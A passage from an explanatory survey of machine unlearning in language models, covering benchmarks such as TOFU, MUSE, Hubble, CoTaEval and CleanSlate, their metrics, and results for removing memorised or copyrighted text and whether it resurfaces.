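Most of the scores given so far compare an edited model with the same model before the edit. Machine unlearning calls for a comparison with the retrained reference model, which usually doesn't exist. Researchers therefore add the text themselves. They take a finished model that has never seen certain material, then train one copy on all of that material and another on everything in it except the forget set. The second copy is the reference, and making it takes only a short round of further training.

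### Two hundred invented authors

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, generated by GPT-4. The first draft was too uniform, with most authors born in the 1970s and book titles that often used the words "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They trained Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on the full set, which raised the overlap between Llama's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98. They trained the reference models on only 99%, 95% or 90% of the authors, leaving 2, 10 or 20 for an editing method to remove from the fully trained models.

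Raw probabilities vary from one training run to the next, so Maini and colleagues instead compute a *truth ratio* R for each question:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length)

The average covers five wrong answers. For example, one question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The reworded right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer with the same phrasing is romance. If a model assigns the wrong answers a typical probability of 0.2 per token and the right one 0.4, R is 0.5. A model that wasn't trained on text about Montenegro has little basis for favoring either answer, so its R should usually be higher. The right answer is reworded because training on a sentence inflates the probability of its exact wording.

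Each model produces one ratio per question, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections of ratios. Let F(r) be the share of questions on which a model's ratio is at most r. The test finds the largest gap between the two models' curves:

D = max over r of |F_edited(r) − F_reference(r)|

It then computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this *forget quality* and set the passing threshold at 0.05. When they compared the unedited Llama model with its reference on 20 authors, p was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

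A pass means only that the test found no difference between the edited and retrained models, and differences are harder to detect when the forget set is small. A forget set covering two authors has 40 questions, so D must exceed about 0.30 before p drops below 0.05. With 400 questions, the threshold is about 0.10.

None of the four simple methods in the original study passed when the forget set was two authors. These included gradient ascent, with and without a retain term, and training the model to reply that it doesn't know. With larger forget sets, some methods reached a high forget quality, but only by ruining the model. One edited model answered a question about an author's plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running".

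Later methods, including NPO with a retain term, did better on this test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 for removing information about two authors.

### The six criteria in MUSE

TOFU consists of short questions and answers, so it can't show whether a model still recites a book. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) is a benchmark built from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter novels. For the books, the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about the same stories, so a perfect edit would remove the novels and leave the encyclopaedia intact. The two starting models each had 7 billion parameters and had not been trained on the articles or the novels.

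Three of the criteria concern the owner of the text. For *word-for-word memory*, the researchers prompt the model with the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. They score the overlap from 0 to 100 by the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For *factual memory*, they ask the model questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the text and score its answers against the correct ones in the same way.

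The third criterion is *membership traces*, meaning signs that a text was in the training set. A membership test exploits the fact that a model tends to find text it has trained on less surprising. The version in MUSE looks at the least probable tokens in each passage. Shi and colleagues run it on passages from the forget set and on held-out passages from the same source that no version of the model has seen. In their convention, the AUC is the share of such pairs in which the forget-set passage looks less familiar than the held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 is a coin toss, and 0 means that the forget-set passage always looks more familiar. They compare the edited model with the reference:

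privacy leak = 100% × (AUC_edited − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference

A method passes if the result lies between −5% and 5%.

The other three criteria matter to the developer. *Remaining usefulness* is the score on questions about the retain set. The last two measure how that score changes with larger forget sets and with repeated requests.

The table below shows gradient ascent and NPO in three forms each: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. It also includes a simplified version of Eldan and Russinovich's method, which subtracts the reinforced copy's influence while the model generates text and omits the retraining on altered answers. Each cell gives the result for news first and books second.

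| Model | Word-for-word memory | Factual memory | Privacy leak (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.4 / 99.8 | 63.9 / 59.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.2 / 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 / 14.3 | 33.1 / 28.9 | 0 / 0 | 55.0 / 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.2 / −25.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 0.0 | 108.1 / −26.5 | 27.3 / 10.7 |
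| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 27.4 / 16.0 | 50.2 / 21.9 | −96.1 / −40.2 | 44.8 / 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.4 / −24.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 / 0.0 | 54.6 / 0.0 | 105.8 / −30.8 | 40.5 / 22.8 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 26.9 / 17.0 | 49.0 / 25.0 | −95.8 / −43.5 | 45.4 / 44.6 |
| Task vector | 57.2 / 99.7 | 66.2 / 52.4 | −99.8 / −57.5 | 55.8 / 64.7 |
| Eldan and Russinovich, simplified | 19.7 / 18.0 | 21.2 / 55.7 | 109.6 / 56.5 | 28.3 / 63.6 |

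The reference model scores well above zero on both kinds of memory, so an edit that brings either score to zero has removed too much. In this table, the models with the lowest memory scores also tend to do much worse on other measures.

Some researchers combine such scores into a single distance from the reference. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) does this for MUSE on a scale that sets the unedited model at 100%. Computing a similar distance from the two memory scores and the usefulness score for news gives about 40% for NPO with the prediction penalty and about 139% for gradient ascent alone. Gradient ascent alone therefore left the model further from the reference than it was before editing.

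For the last two criteria, Shi and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. The edited models became less useful as the set grew. They also split the larger set into four removal requests and processed them one after another, and usefulness again tended to fall with each one. A company can't always avoid this by saving up requests, because European data protection law sets a deadline for each.

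### Forgetting too much

A model can fail the membership test in two ways. Suppose a hospital removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model. If the model still fits the record unusually well, a tester can infer that the hospital trained on it. If the model fits the record far worse than other patients' records, the tester can infer that it was removed, and therefore that the hospital once trained on it.

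On the news articles, this reversal was nearly complete. The reference model's AUC was 0.47, so the leak of 105.8% for NPO with retain training corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. In roughly 97 of 100 pairs, the article from the forget set looked less familiar than one that was not in the training data. Before the edit, it had looked more familiar in almost every pair. A tester who knew about the edit could reverse the guess and identify the removed articles nearly as reliably as before.

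On news, only gradient ascent used alone came close to passing, at 5.2%, and it had destroyed the model. A collapsed model may assign about equally low probability to all text, which makes the forget set hard to distinguish from other text without making the model resemble the reference. On the books, every method stayed well outside the permitted range.

How much a remaining trace of the text matters depends on the person affected. A patient wants no trace to remain, while a novelist who only wants a chatbot to stop reciting a chapter may not care. A novelist in a dispute over training may prefer that the trace survive. In each case, the trace is still useful to researchers because it is a difference from the retrained model that a recitation test would miss.

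### Which measures to trust

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 small models on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in forms ranging from biographies to paraphrased questions, and 30 without those facts. A *faithful* measure should separate the two groups. They then checked on several hundred edited models whether each measure was *robust*, meaning that its result held after rounding of the weights and brief retraining on the forget set.

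Of the 12 measures, *extraction strength*, which reflects how little of a text a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly, did best overall. It scored 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.79 for robustness, both out of 1. TOFU's truth ratio was the most faithful at 0.95, but its robustness was only 0.59. The membership tests scored between 0.81 and 0.93 for faithfulness, but only between 0.48 and 0.57 for robustness. Word overlap, which MUSE uses for three of its criteria, scored 0.79 for faithfulness and 0.64 for robustness. A single passing score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence, and a pass on a membership test is especially likely to be temporary.

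Dorna and colleagues also compared eight editing methods on TOFU, giving each method 27 attempts to find good settings. The table shows some of the results. A higher memory score means that the model retains less of the forget set, and a higher privacy score means that its membership traces are closer to the reference model's.

| Model | Memory | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
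| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

SimNPO matched the reference on memory and usefulness but not on privacy. Gradient ascent forgot far more than the reference and had the worst privacy score of all. NPO scored 0.06 on privacy despite its earlier passes on TOFU's statistical test, but the two studies used different models, measures and settings. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by memory and usefulness alone, since a developer without a reference model can't check privacy while tuning. Shi and colleagues gave the methods more help by stopping most edits once usefulness fell below the reference model's score, which no developer would have in practice.

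The ranking is flawed because the memory score keeps rising as a model forgets more than the reference model did. As a result, the reference model gets only 0.58 when the three scores are combined with a harmonic mean. Dorna and colleagues found that combining the scores differently produced a very different order.

### Newer methods on the same tests

Some newer papers still treat forgetting more than a retrained model does as an advantage. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that can make them outperform retrained models at forgetting. The addition also brought the privacy leak on MUSE closer to zero in many cases, which is better evidence that edited models are getting closer to retrained ones.

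Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, report some of the lowest scores for factual memory. Their method suppresses tokens most strongly while the model still predicts them confidently, and less once it has forgotten them. They added 400 questions to MUSE's 100 about Harry Potter because such a small set might be biased. The larger set changed some methods' scores; one competitor scored 19.7 on the original questions and 13.3 on all 500.

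On the full set, CALIBURN lowered factual memory in Llama 3.2 3B from 40.0 to 2.3, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 60.5 to 52.2. With a retain term, CALIBURN lowered factual memory to zero and MMLU only to 59.5, while NPO with a retain term left factual memory at 33.6. When the forget set was just 132 short questions and answers about the novels, CALIBURN still reduced the memory score to 0.7.

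These are large improvements in forgetting, but the Harry Potter experiment has no retrained reference, because Llama 3.2 learned about the novels during its original training and nobody has a version trained without them. In MUSE, a different model that had never seen the novels scored 28.9 on the questions about them. The two models aren't directly comparable, but a score of zero probably means CALIBURN lowered the score further than retraining without the novels would have. The questions also measure knowledge of the story rather than recitation of the text.

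Yang and colleagues had retrained models for comparison on TOFU, where they edited Phi-1.5. CALIBURN passed the statistical test with 2 authors to remove, the easiest case, but failed with 10 and 20. A rival method, WGA, passed with 2 and 10 but failed with 20.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, running eleven methods on both benchmarks. They scored each method on forgetting, retention, membership traces and *auditability*, which is whether a company can produce evidence that it carried out a deletion. To score auditability, they measure how far each text's average log-probability per token falls from the original model to the edited one, and check whether this drop separates the forget set from the retain set. Only the company can run this check, because only it has both models.

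No method did well on all four measures. In the results for Llama 3 8B with 20 TOFU authors, where 1 is the best score, five methods scored at least 0.90 for retention but no more than 0.71 for hiding membership traces. The other six scored at least 0.86 for hiding traces but no more than 0.61 for retention. The gap to retrained models has narrowed on individual measures since 2024, but no method in these comparisons has closed it on all of them by editing the weights alone.

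Tiwary and colleagues came closest to matching a retrained model by keeping the original model and using the edited one as a detector. The original model drafts every answer. If a draft contains material to which the original assigns a high probability and the edited model a low one, the system rejects the draft and tries again with those words blocked. On the same TOFU task, average retention rose from 0.63 to 0.96 and the score for hiding traces rose from 0.75 to 0.99. But on MUSE's news articles, where the forget and retain sets resemble each other more, the detector rejected legitimate answers and average retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The system also leaves the text in the original model's weights and only filters it out of the answers.

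### Hubble: text planted during the original training

In TOFU and MUSE, the text enters the model in a short final round of training, whereas a novel in a commercial model was mixed in with the rest of the training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the commercial case by training pairs of models from scratch. In each pair, the *standard* model was trained on ordinary web text, and the *perturbed* model was trained on the same text with extra passages inserted at random points. These passages included excerpts from old books, invented biographies and test questions. Each appeared between 0 and 256 times, and together they made up only 0.016% of the larger training set of 500 billion tokens. The standard model can serve as a reference because it was not trained on the insertions at any stage.

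For the unlearning tests, Wei and colleagues used the perturbed model with 8 billion parameters and took passages from little-known books and biographies that had appeared 256 times in its training. Half of them became the forget set. The model was supposed to keep the other half, which tested whether an edit could remove one set without damaging another of the same kind. The researchers tried a range of settings for each of three methods: RMU, a related method called representation rerouting, and SatImp, which changes how much each token counts in the forget loss. For the book passages, they measured the average log-probability per token, and for the biographies, how accurately the model picked out a missing personal detail.

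None of the three methods matched the standard model on the forget set and the perturbed model on everything else, though SatImp came closest. They moved the model towards the standard one on the forget set, but also damaged its memory of the passages it should have kept. The initial retain set was general Wikipedia text, so Wei and colleagues repeated the tests using the passages they wanted to protect as the retain set. The pattern stayed the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse. Removing one obscure book at a publisher's request could therefore also damage the model's memory of similar books.

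### From small models to commercial ones

Hubble also gives reasons to be careful with the other benchmarks. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only in the last quarter of training, the model memorised more than when they spread the same passages throughout. When they inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. TOFU and MUSE add their text in a final round of training, so the model has had little chance to forget it. That text may also be easier to separate from the rest of the model's knowledge, in which case the benchmarks would overstate how well the editing methods work.

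Membership test results carry over least well from benchmarks to commercial models. On the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model, the tests could hardly distinguish book passages included once in the training data from passages never included, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection). AUCs rose to 0.72 to 0.81 for passages included 16 times and 0.95 to 1 for those included 256 times. MUSE's models had trained on each text five times in a short final round, which made the texts easy to detect. If a commercial model trained on an obscure book once among trillions of tokens, a membership test might find no trace of it even before an edit, so finding none afterwards would not show that the edit had removed it.

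The benchmarks also supply an exact forget set and a matching retain set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer would have to find both. It is also uncertain whether the results hold at larger scale. Hubble's largest training set is about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's, which has 15 trillion tokens, and Hubble's larger models memorised passages after fewer repetitions than its smaller ones.

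Larger models may lose less of their other knowledge when edited. Tiwary and colleagues found that smaller models were more prone to forgetting too much and losing other knowledge. With a retain term, CALIBURN lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.2 3B by about one point, but lowered that of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model by only 0.12 points. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models come from different families and the researchers edited the larger one through a small set of added weights.

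On balance, the failures are more informative about commercial models than the successes. A method that passes on TOFU might still fail on a novel scattered through a commercial training set. But if a method can't match a retrained model even with a clean forget set, known copies and a small model, there is little reason to expect it to do so in the harder commercial case.

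## What happens when a request names a whole song or book?

A music publisher who objects to a model's output will usually name a song and perhaps send the lyrics, but cannot list the training documents from which the model learned to recite it. The developer therefore has no ready-made forget set. The developer can edit the model's weights, instruct the model not to recite the song, or check its output against the lyrics.

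### Instructions, filters and edits compared

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on a benchmark called CoTaEval. The benchmark uses a blocklist of texts that the model must not reproduce, but the model should still be able to answer questions about them, because copyright doesn't protect facts. To simulate memorisation, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on CNN news articles. They then gave it the opening of each article and compared its continuation with the original.

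The simplest option is a *system prompt*, an instruction that a developer places before every conversation. Wei and colleagues tried six, including three from companies' products, and reported results for the best one. An instruction to respect copyright needs no blocklist, but it works only if the model recognises a protected text and follows the instruction.

Other options intervene as the model picks each token. *MemFree* checks whether the next token would complete a sequence of words on the blocklist, and if so it takes the next most probable token instead. *Reversed context-aware decoding*, or R-CAD, searches the blocklist for the text closest to the prompt and runs the model both with and without that text in view. It then computes

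new score = (1 + α) × score without the text − α × score with the text

This resembles Eldan and Russinovich's subtraction, but the subtracted scores come from the model when it is shown the protected text, rather than from a reinforced copy. In the earlier example, "Potter" scored 5, "Smith" 2 and "a" 1. If showing the model the novel raises "Potter" to 8 and changes nothing else, then with α = 1 the new score of "Potter" is 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, the same as "Smith", and its probability falls from 0.94 to 0.42. A cruder method, *top-k perturbation*, adds random noise to the scores of the most probable tokens and needs no blocklist.

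For editing, the researchers used the four unlearning methods from the original TOFU study, including preference optimisation, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. They did not test NPO or RMU.

In the table, the copying score is the chance that a method's output resembles the original less than another randomly chosen method's output does, across eight similarity measures. The fact columns show how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, out of 100. Higher is better throughout.

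| Method | Avoiding copying | Facts in blocked articles | Facts in other articles | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Top-k perturbation | 28.9 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
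| Gradient ascent, retain term | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

No method did best on every measure. Preference optimisation was the best at avoiding copying, but the model lost 30% of its score on facts from the blocked articles and 39% on facts from the others. Its score on a conversation test also fell from 4.7 to 2.4. Some loss of facts from the blocked articles is expected after unlearning, but that doesn't justify the loss from the other articles.

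R-CAD scored high for facts only because it rarely acted, so slower output is not its only drawback. It intervenes only when its search finds a close match on the blocklist. When Wei and colleagues simulated a search that found the right article for every question, the score for facts in blocked articles fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

MemFree has a different weakness in that it recognises only exact matches. The model often misspelled a word or added an extra space, which broke the match, and then carried on with the article. The system prompt did well for such a simple method, but some continuations still contained long copied stretches. The copying score only ranks the methods against one another, so a publisher can't tell how much copying remains, even from a score of 66.2.

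Editing the weights does not help when a chatbot copies from a web page it has just retrieved. To test that case, the researchers put protected articles into the prompts of unmodified models. With Llama 2 7B, the system prompt scored 59.1 for avoiding copying and MemFree scored 45.7. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the system prompt scored 28.4 and MemFree scored 62.8. An instruction that works on one model may therefore do little on another, even within the same family.

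### Filtering for the worst case

A single long quotation can lead to a lawsuit, even if a model copies little on average. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, therefore counted the responses that contained any long quotation from a large collection of text. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and another on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. After this training, around 20% of the responses contained a verbatim quotation of more than 100 characters. The longest match with the *Times* articles was 542 characters, and adding a system prompt didn't shorten it.

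BloomScrub filters finished responses. It records every 25-character sequence from the protected collection in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. It then looks up each 25-character sequence in the response and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. It ignores spacing, punctuation and capitals, so it can catch a quotation with an extra space, which MemFree would miss. If a quotation exceeds the permitted length, a second model is told to rewrite the response and reword that quotation, and the check runs again. After a set number of failed attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

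BloomScrub reduced the share of responses with a quotation over 100 characters to 0.0% on the *Times* articles and 0.1% on the others. The longest match with an original article fell to 54 characters or fewer. Scores on factual questions went from 47.9 to 47.8 on the *Times* articles and stayed at 27.7 on the others. Quotations over 50 characters remained in 10.9% of responses on the *Times* articles and 5.6% on the others. Many of these contained long names that nobody could reword, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Allowing refusals eliminated these quotations too, but made the answers slightly less relevant on average.

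On these figures, a filter preserves facts much better than the unlearning methods in CoTaEval, although the two studies used different models. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. The filter's guarantee covers only exact wording from texts in the collection, and Zhang and colleagues describe paraphrase and other non-literal copying as an open problem.

### How a song spreads through training data

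A filter needs only a copy of the protected text, but an unlearning method needs examples to train on. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call the choice of these examples *forget set curation*. In August 2026 they published CleanSlate, a benchmark for it with 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from the free online library Project Gutenberg.

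They began by searching public training collections for exact runs of words from each work. The lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear on lyrics sites, but also in a Python file on GitHub, a Stack Overflow answer that uses them as filler text, a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob and a food review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. In one collection of 10 billion tokens, matching runs of at least five words covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of at least 25 words covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. A developer who searched only for complete copies of the lyrics would miss most of these matches.

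Lyrics can spread widely online within a month of a song's release. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 contained all of its lyrics, with some 50-word passages appearing more than 10,000 times.

New songs also reuse older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the 10-billion-token collection's cutoff date, but about 20% of its text appears in that collection in runs of at least seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Other new songs share phrases with religious texts, forum posts and reviews. If a developer responds to a request about "Red Terror" by putting every matching document in the forget set, the model may lose the poem as well.

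These searches give only a rough idea of which documents a model learned a song from, because many five-word runs are stock phrases and exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and copies with different formatting. The passages that models could recite, especially choruses, tended to have the most matches, but Jha and colleagues don't claim that any particular document caused a model to learn them.

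### From a title to a forget set

CleanSlate tests six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, Jha and colleagues drew 50 works that it could partly recite and treated them as a single request. A work qualified if at least 5% of its passages were extractable. Only 38 works qualified for Olmo 3 7B. The researchers measured extraction as Cooper and colleagues had done for books, with the same probability threshold of 0.001, but used shorter passages, with 100 characters as the prompt and the next 100 as the test.

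A hundred characters come to about 18 words, roughly half the accepted minimum for evidence of memorisation. If they make about 25 tokens, a model needs an average probability of about 76% per token to pass the test, compared with 87% for a 50-token passage. This is a bigger problem in songs because they repeat. Two of the models assign high probabilities to parts of The Weeknd's "Drive", which came out after their training data ended, because the 100 characters they receive are nearly identical to the 100 that follow. Cooper objects to extraction tests in which the prompt gives away the answer, as a repeated chorus does. Some of CleanSlate's extractable passages are therefore merely predictable, and a model that never saw the song might also pass the test on them.

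The benchmark also tests whether an edited model retains facts about the works. Its 12,088 questions cover details in the songs and books, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep (the cupboard under the stairs). A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of two other models could answer without seeing the text. Before editing, the six models answered between 22% and 35% of the questions correctly.

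To turn a request into a forget set, Jha and colleagues used ordinary search tools. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the work and gives rare words more weight. Another tool, Infini-gram, finds exact matches. The researchers cut the retrieved text into pairs of 100-character passages, with at most 128 pairs per work, and used these pairs to train the model. With BM25 and a sample of pretraining data, they gave the same forget sets to three unlearning methods. The results below are averages for Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B:

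| Method | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works | Change on six general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |

The figure for RMU averages results from one badly damaged model and two that barely changed. RMU removed 97.0% of the requested passages from Llama, but it also removed 94.7% of the passages from other works and cut accuracy in school mathematics from 50.6% to about 2%. It removed almost none of the requested passages from the other two models. UNDIAL removed at least 96.7% of the requested passages from every model and left most general abilities intact, though reading comprehension fell by 7.7 points.

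Part of the gap between SimNPO and UNDIAL probably comes from the settings. SimNPO went through the examples once, with the forget loss weighted at an eighth of the retain loss, while UNDIAL went through them twice with equal weights. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that UNDIAL is the stronger method regardless of settings. It does show that the search tools had found enough text to suppress the songs, so SimNPO's weak result can't be blamed on the forget sets alone.

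None of the three methods suppressed the requested works while sparing the others. With the same search method on all six models, only Olmo 3 32B under SimNPO lost clearly more of the requested passages than of the rest (43.1% against 30.8%). The retain set may have contributed, because it was Wikipedia text and nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping other songs. A retain set of songs might help, although a similar change made little difference in the Hubble experiments.

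A developer may welcome this collateral suppression when a request about 50 songs also stops the model from reciting thousands of other copyrighted songs. But the other works include public-domain books such as *The Communist Manifesto*, which anyone may quote, and in practice they could include songs the developer has paid to use. The breadth of the loss also suggests that the edit made the model worse at reciting in general, rather than removing what it had learned from particular works.

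### Training on the test passages

Poor search results might still explain why the edits spread so widely. To test this, Jha and colleagues skipped the search and made a forget set from the reference text of the 50 works, cut into the same passages they later used for testing. Averaged over all six models, SimNPO then removed 99.4% of the extractable passages from the requested works, but also 86.3% of those from the other works.

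They treat this as a stress test because the forget set and the test contain the same passages. A high score shows that the models can stop producing those passages, but it is little evidence of whether they would produce the same lyrics after a different prompt. The input is less artificial than the test, since a publisher could easily supply the full lyrics. The 86.3% is more informative because it rules out bad search results as the whole explanation for the loss of other works. Even a forget set containing only the requested works caused the model to lose most of the others.

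The other side effects varied by model and method. Under SimNPO, accuracy on CleanSlate's factual questions fell by 6.5 points on average and by 21.9 points for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. With the same passages on three of the models, UNDIAL removed all the requested passages and 84.1% of the others, but average performance on the general tests didn't fall.

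Songs outside the request lost a larger share of their extractable passages than books outside it. SimNPO removed 99.5% of these passages from the songs and 66.9% from the books. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the choruses, idioms and stock phrases that songs share. The figures for books are less certain because a request for 50 works usually included only one or two books.

### Characters, plot and style

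All these tests concern wording, but copyright can protect more than a work's wording. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that copyright strongly protects distinctive characters and developed fictional worlds, so an output may infringe by recreating them in new words. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) used ideas from European Union copyright law to test whether unlearning affects these elements too.

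The researchers chose out-of-copyright works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 and had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B in each language on about 500 pairs, each consisting of a request for a scene and the matching passage. They used NPO to remove about 130 of the pairs and keep about 350. The forget set included every work by some authors but only particular books by others.

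Their scoring system, PSALM, uses another language model, GPT-5-nano, to compare each output with the original passage. The model scores similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, order of scenes and world-building. For narrative voice, for example, it weighs point of view, the narrator's distance from the characters and the use of tense together with other features. A score of 0 means clearly different and 1 means nearly identical. Separate scores cover parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements of a genre, which may make a similarity lawful.

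After the initial training, the models scored close to 1 on all six kinds of similarity. NPO then reduced exact matches on the forget set to zero and also made the outputs much less similar in style and content. Scores for writing style and narrative voice fell to between about 0.25 and 0.35, and scores for characters, plot, scenes and world-building fell to between 0.15 and 0.35. But some individual outputs still scored as very similar or nearly identical to the original, especially in their characters and world-building.

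Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that traces of the works remained, because the original model had scored lower before it was trained on any of them. In English, it averaged 0.18 for style and voice and 0.21 for the other elements. But the comparison isn't fair, because the original model was given abstract scenarios, while the edited one was given the requests from its training, which mention characters, settings or events from the book and ask for a scene in the author's style. Even a model that was never trained on the book might score higher on those requests. And where the forget set included only some of an author's books, the model could still learn the author's style from the rest. The experiment didn't include a retrained reference model, which would have accounted for both problems.

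The works in the retain set, which nobody had asked to remove, provide better evidence that a model can lose a work's exact wording but keep much of its style. In English, the rate of exact matches for these works fell from 1.00 to 0.55, while the score for narrative voice fell only from 0.99 to 0.86 and the score for world-building from 0.98 to 0.89. The prompts can't explain style scores this high, because similar prompts produced much lower ones on the forget set.

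How closely these scores match legal judgements is uncertain. GPT-5-nano gave about the expected score in roughly 95% of trials on 50 pairs of texts, but the researchers wrote those pairs themselves, and no copyright lawyers checked the ratings. The experiment also used a very small model, and its passages were too short to show whether a model copies a plot over several chapters.

A request that names a whole book does not specify whether the developer should remove only its wording or its characters as well. If the owner objects only to copied sentences, the model can keep its knowledge of the story. CleanSlate counts it as a success if an edited model still knows where Harry Potter sleeps, but a model can use the same knowledge to write a new story about him. If the owner also objects to new stories about the characters, the model would have to lose many of the facts that CoTaEval and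 CleanSlate try to preserve.

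## Is the erased text really gone?

Most tests examine an edited model as its developer left it, and many record only one answer to each question. But users ask the same question again, compress the model to run on a cheaper computer, or train it further on their own documents. If the erased text reappears after any of these, the edit probably suppressed the text rather than removing it. Testers again need to give the retrained reference model the same treatment, because a model that never saw the text may also produce parts of it.

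### Many answers to one question

TOFU and MUSE normally have the model choose its most probable token at every step, so it answers a question the same way each time. Commercial chatbots choose partly at random. To see how much this matters, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew 200 answers to each question about erased material. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer out of k. When each answer either gives away the fact or doesn't, the estimate is

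leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of answers drawn, c is the number that gave away the fact, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose 2 of the 200 answers are revealing. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, but 128 attempts succeed 87% of the time.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, with 20 of TOFU's invented authors to forget:

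| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |

The reference model never saw these authors, yet it got 62% of the facts right when given 128 attempts. Lucky guesses must account for much of this. One question based on MUSE's news articles was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. One of the retrained model's 64 answers gave the correct number, 669.

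So only the excess over the reference is evidence of memory. At 128 answers, the excess is 0.12 for NPO and 0.26 for the unedited model. NPO therefore removed roughly half of what the model had memorized about the authors. That is less than its benchmark scores suggest, but more than Reisizadeh and colleagues imply when they call the forgetting an illusion.

Sampling settings also matter. When the researchers restricted the model to the most probable tokens that together made up 20% of the probability, the number of attempts made almost no difference on TOFU. A company that runs its own model can impose this limit, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove it.

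### Fan fiction and other derived text

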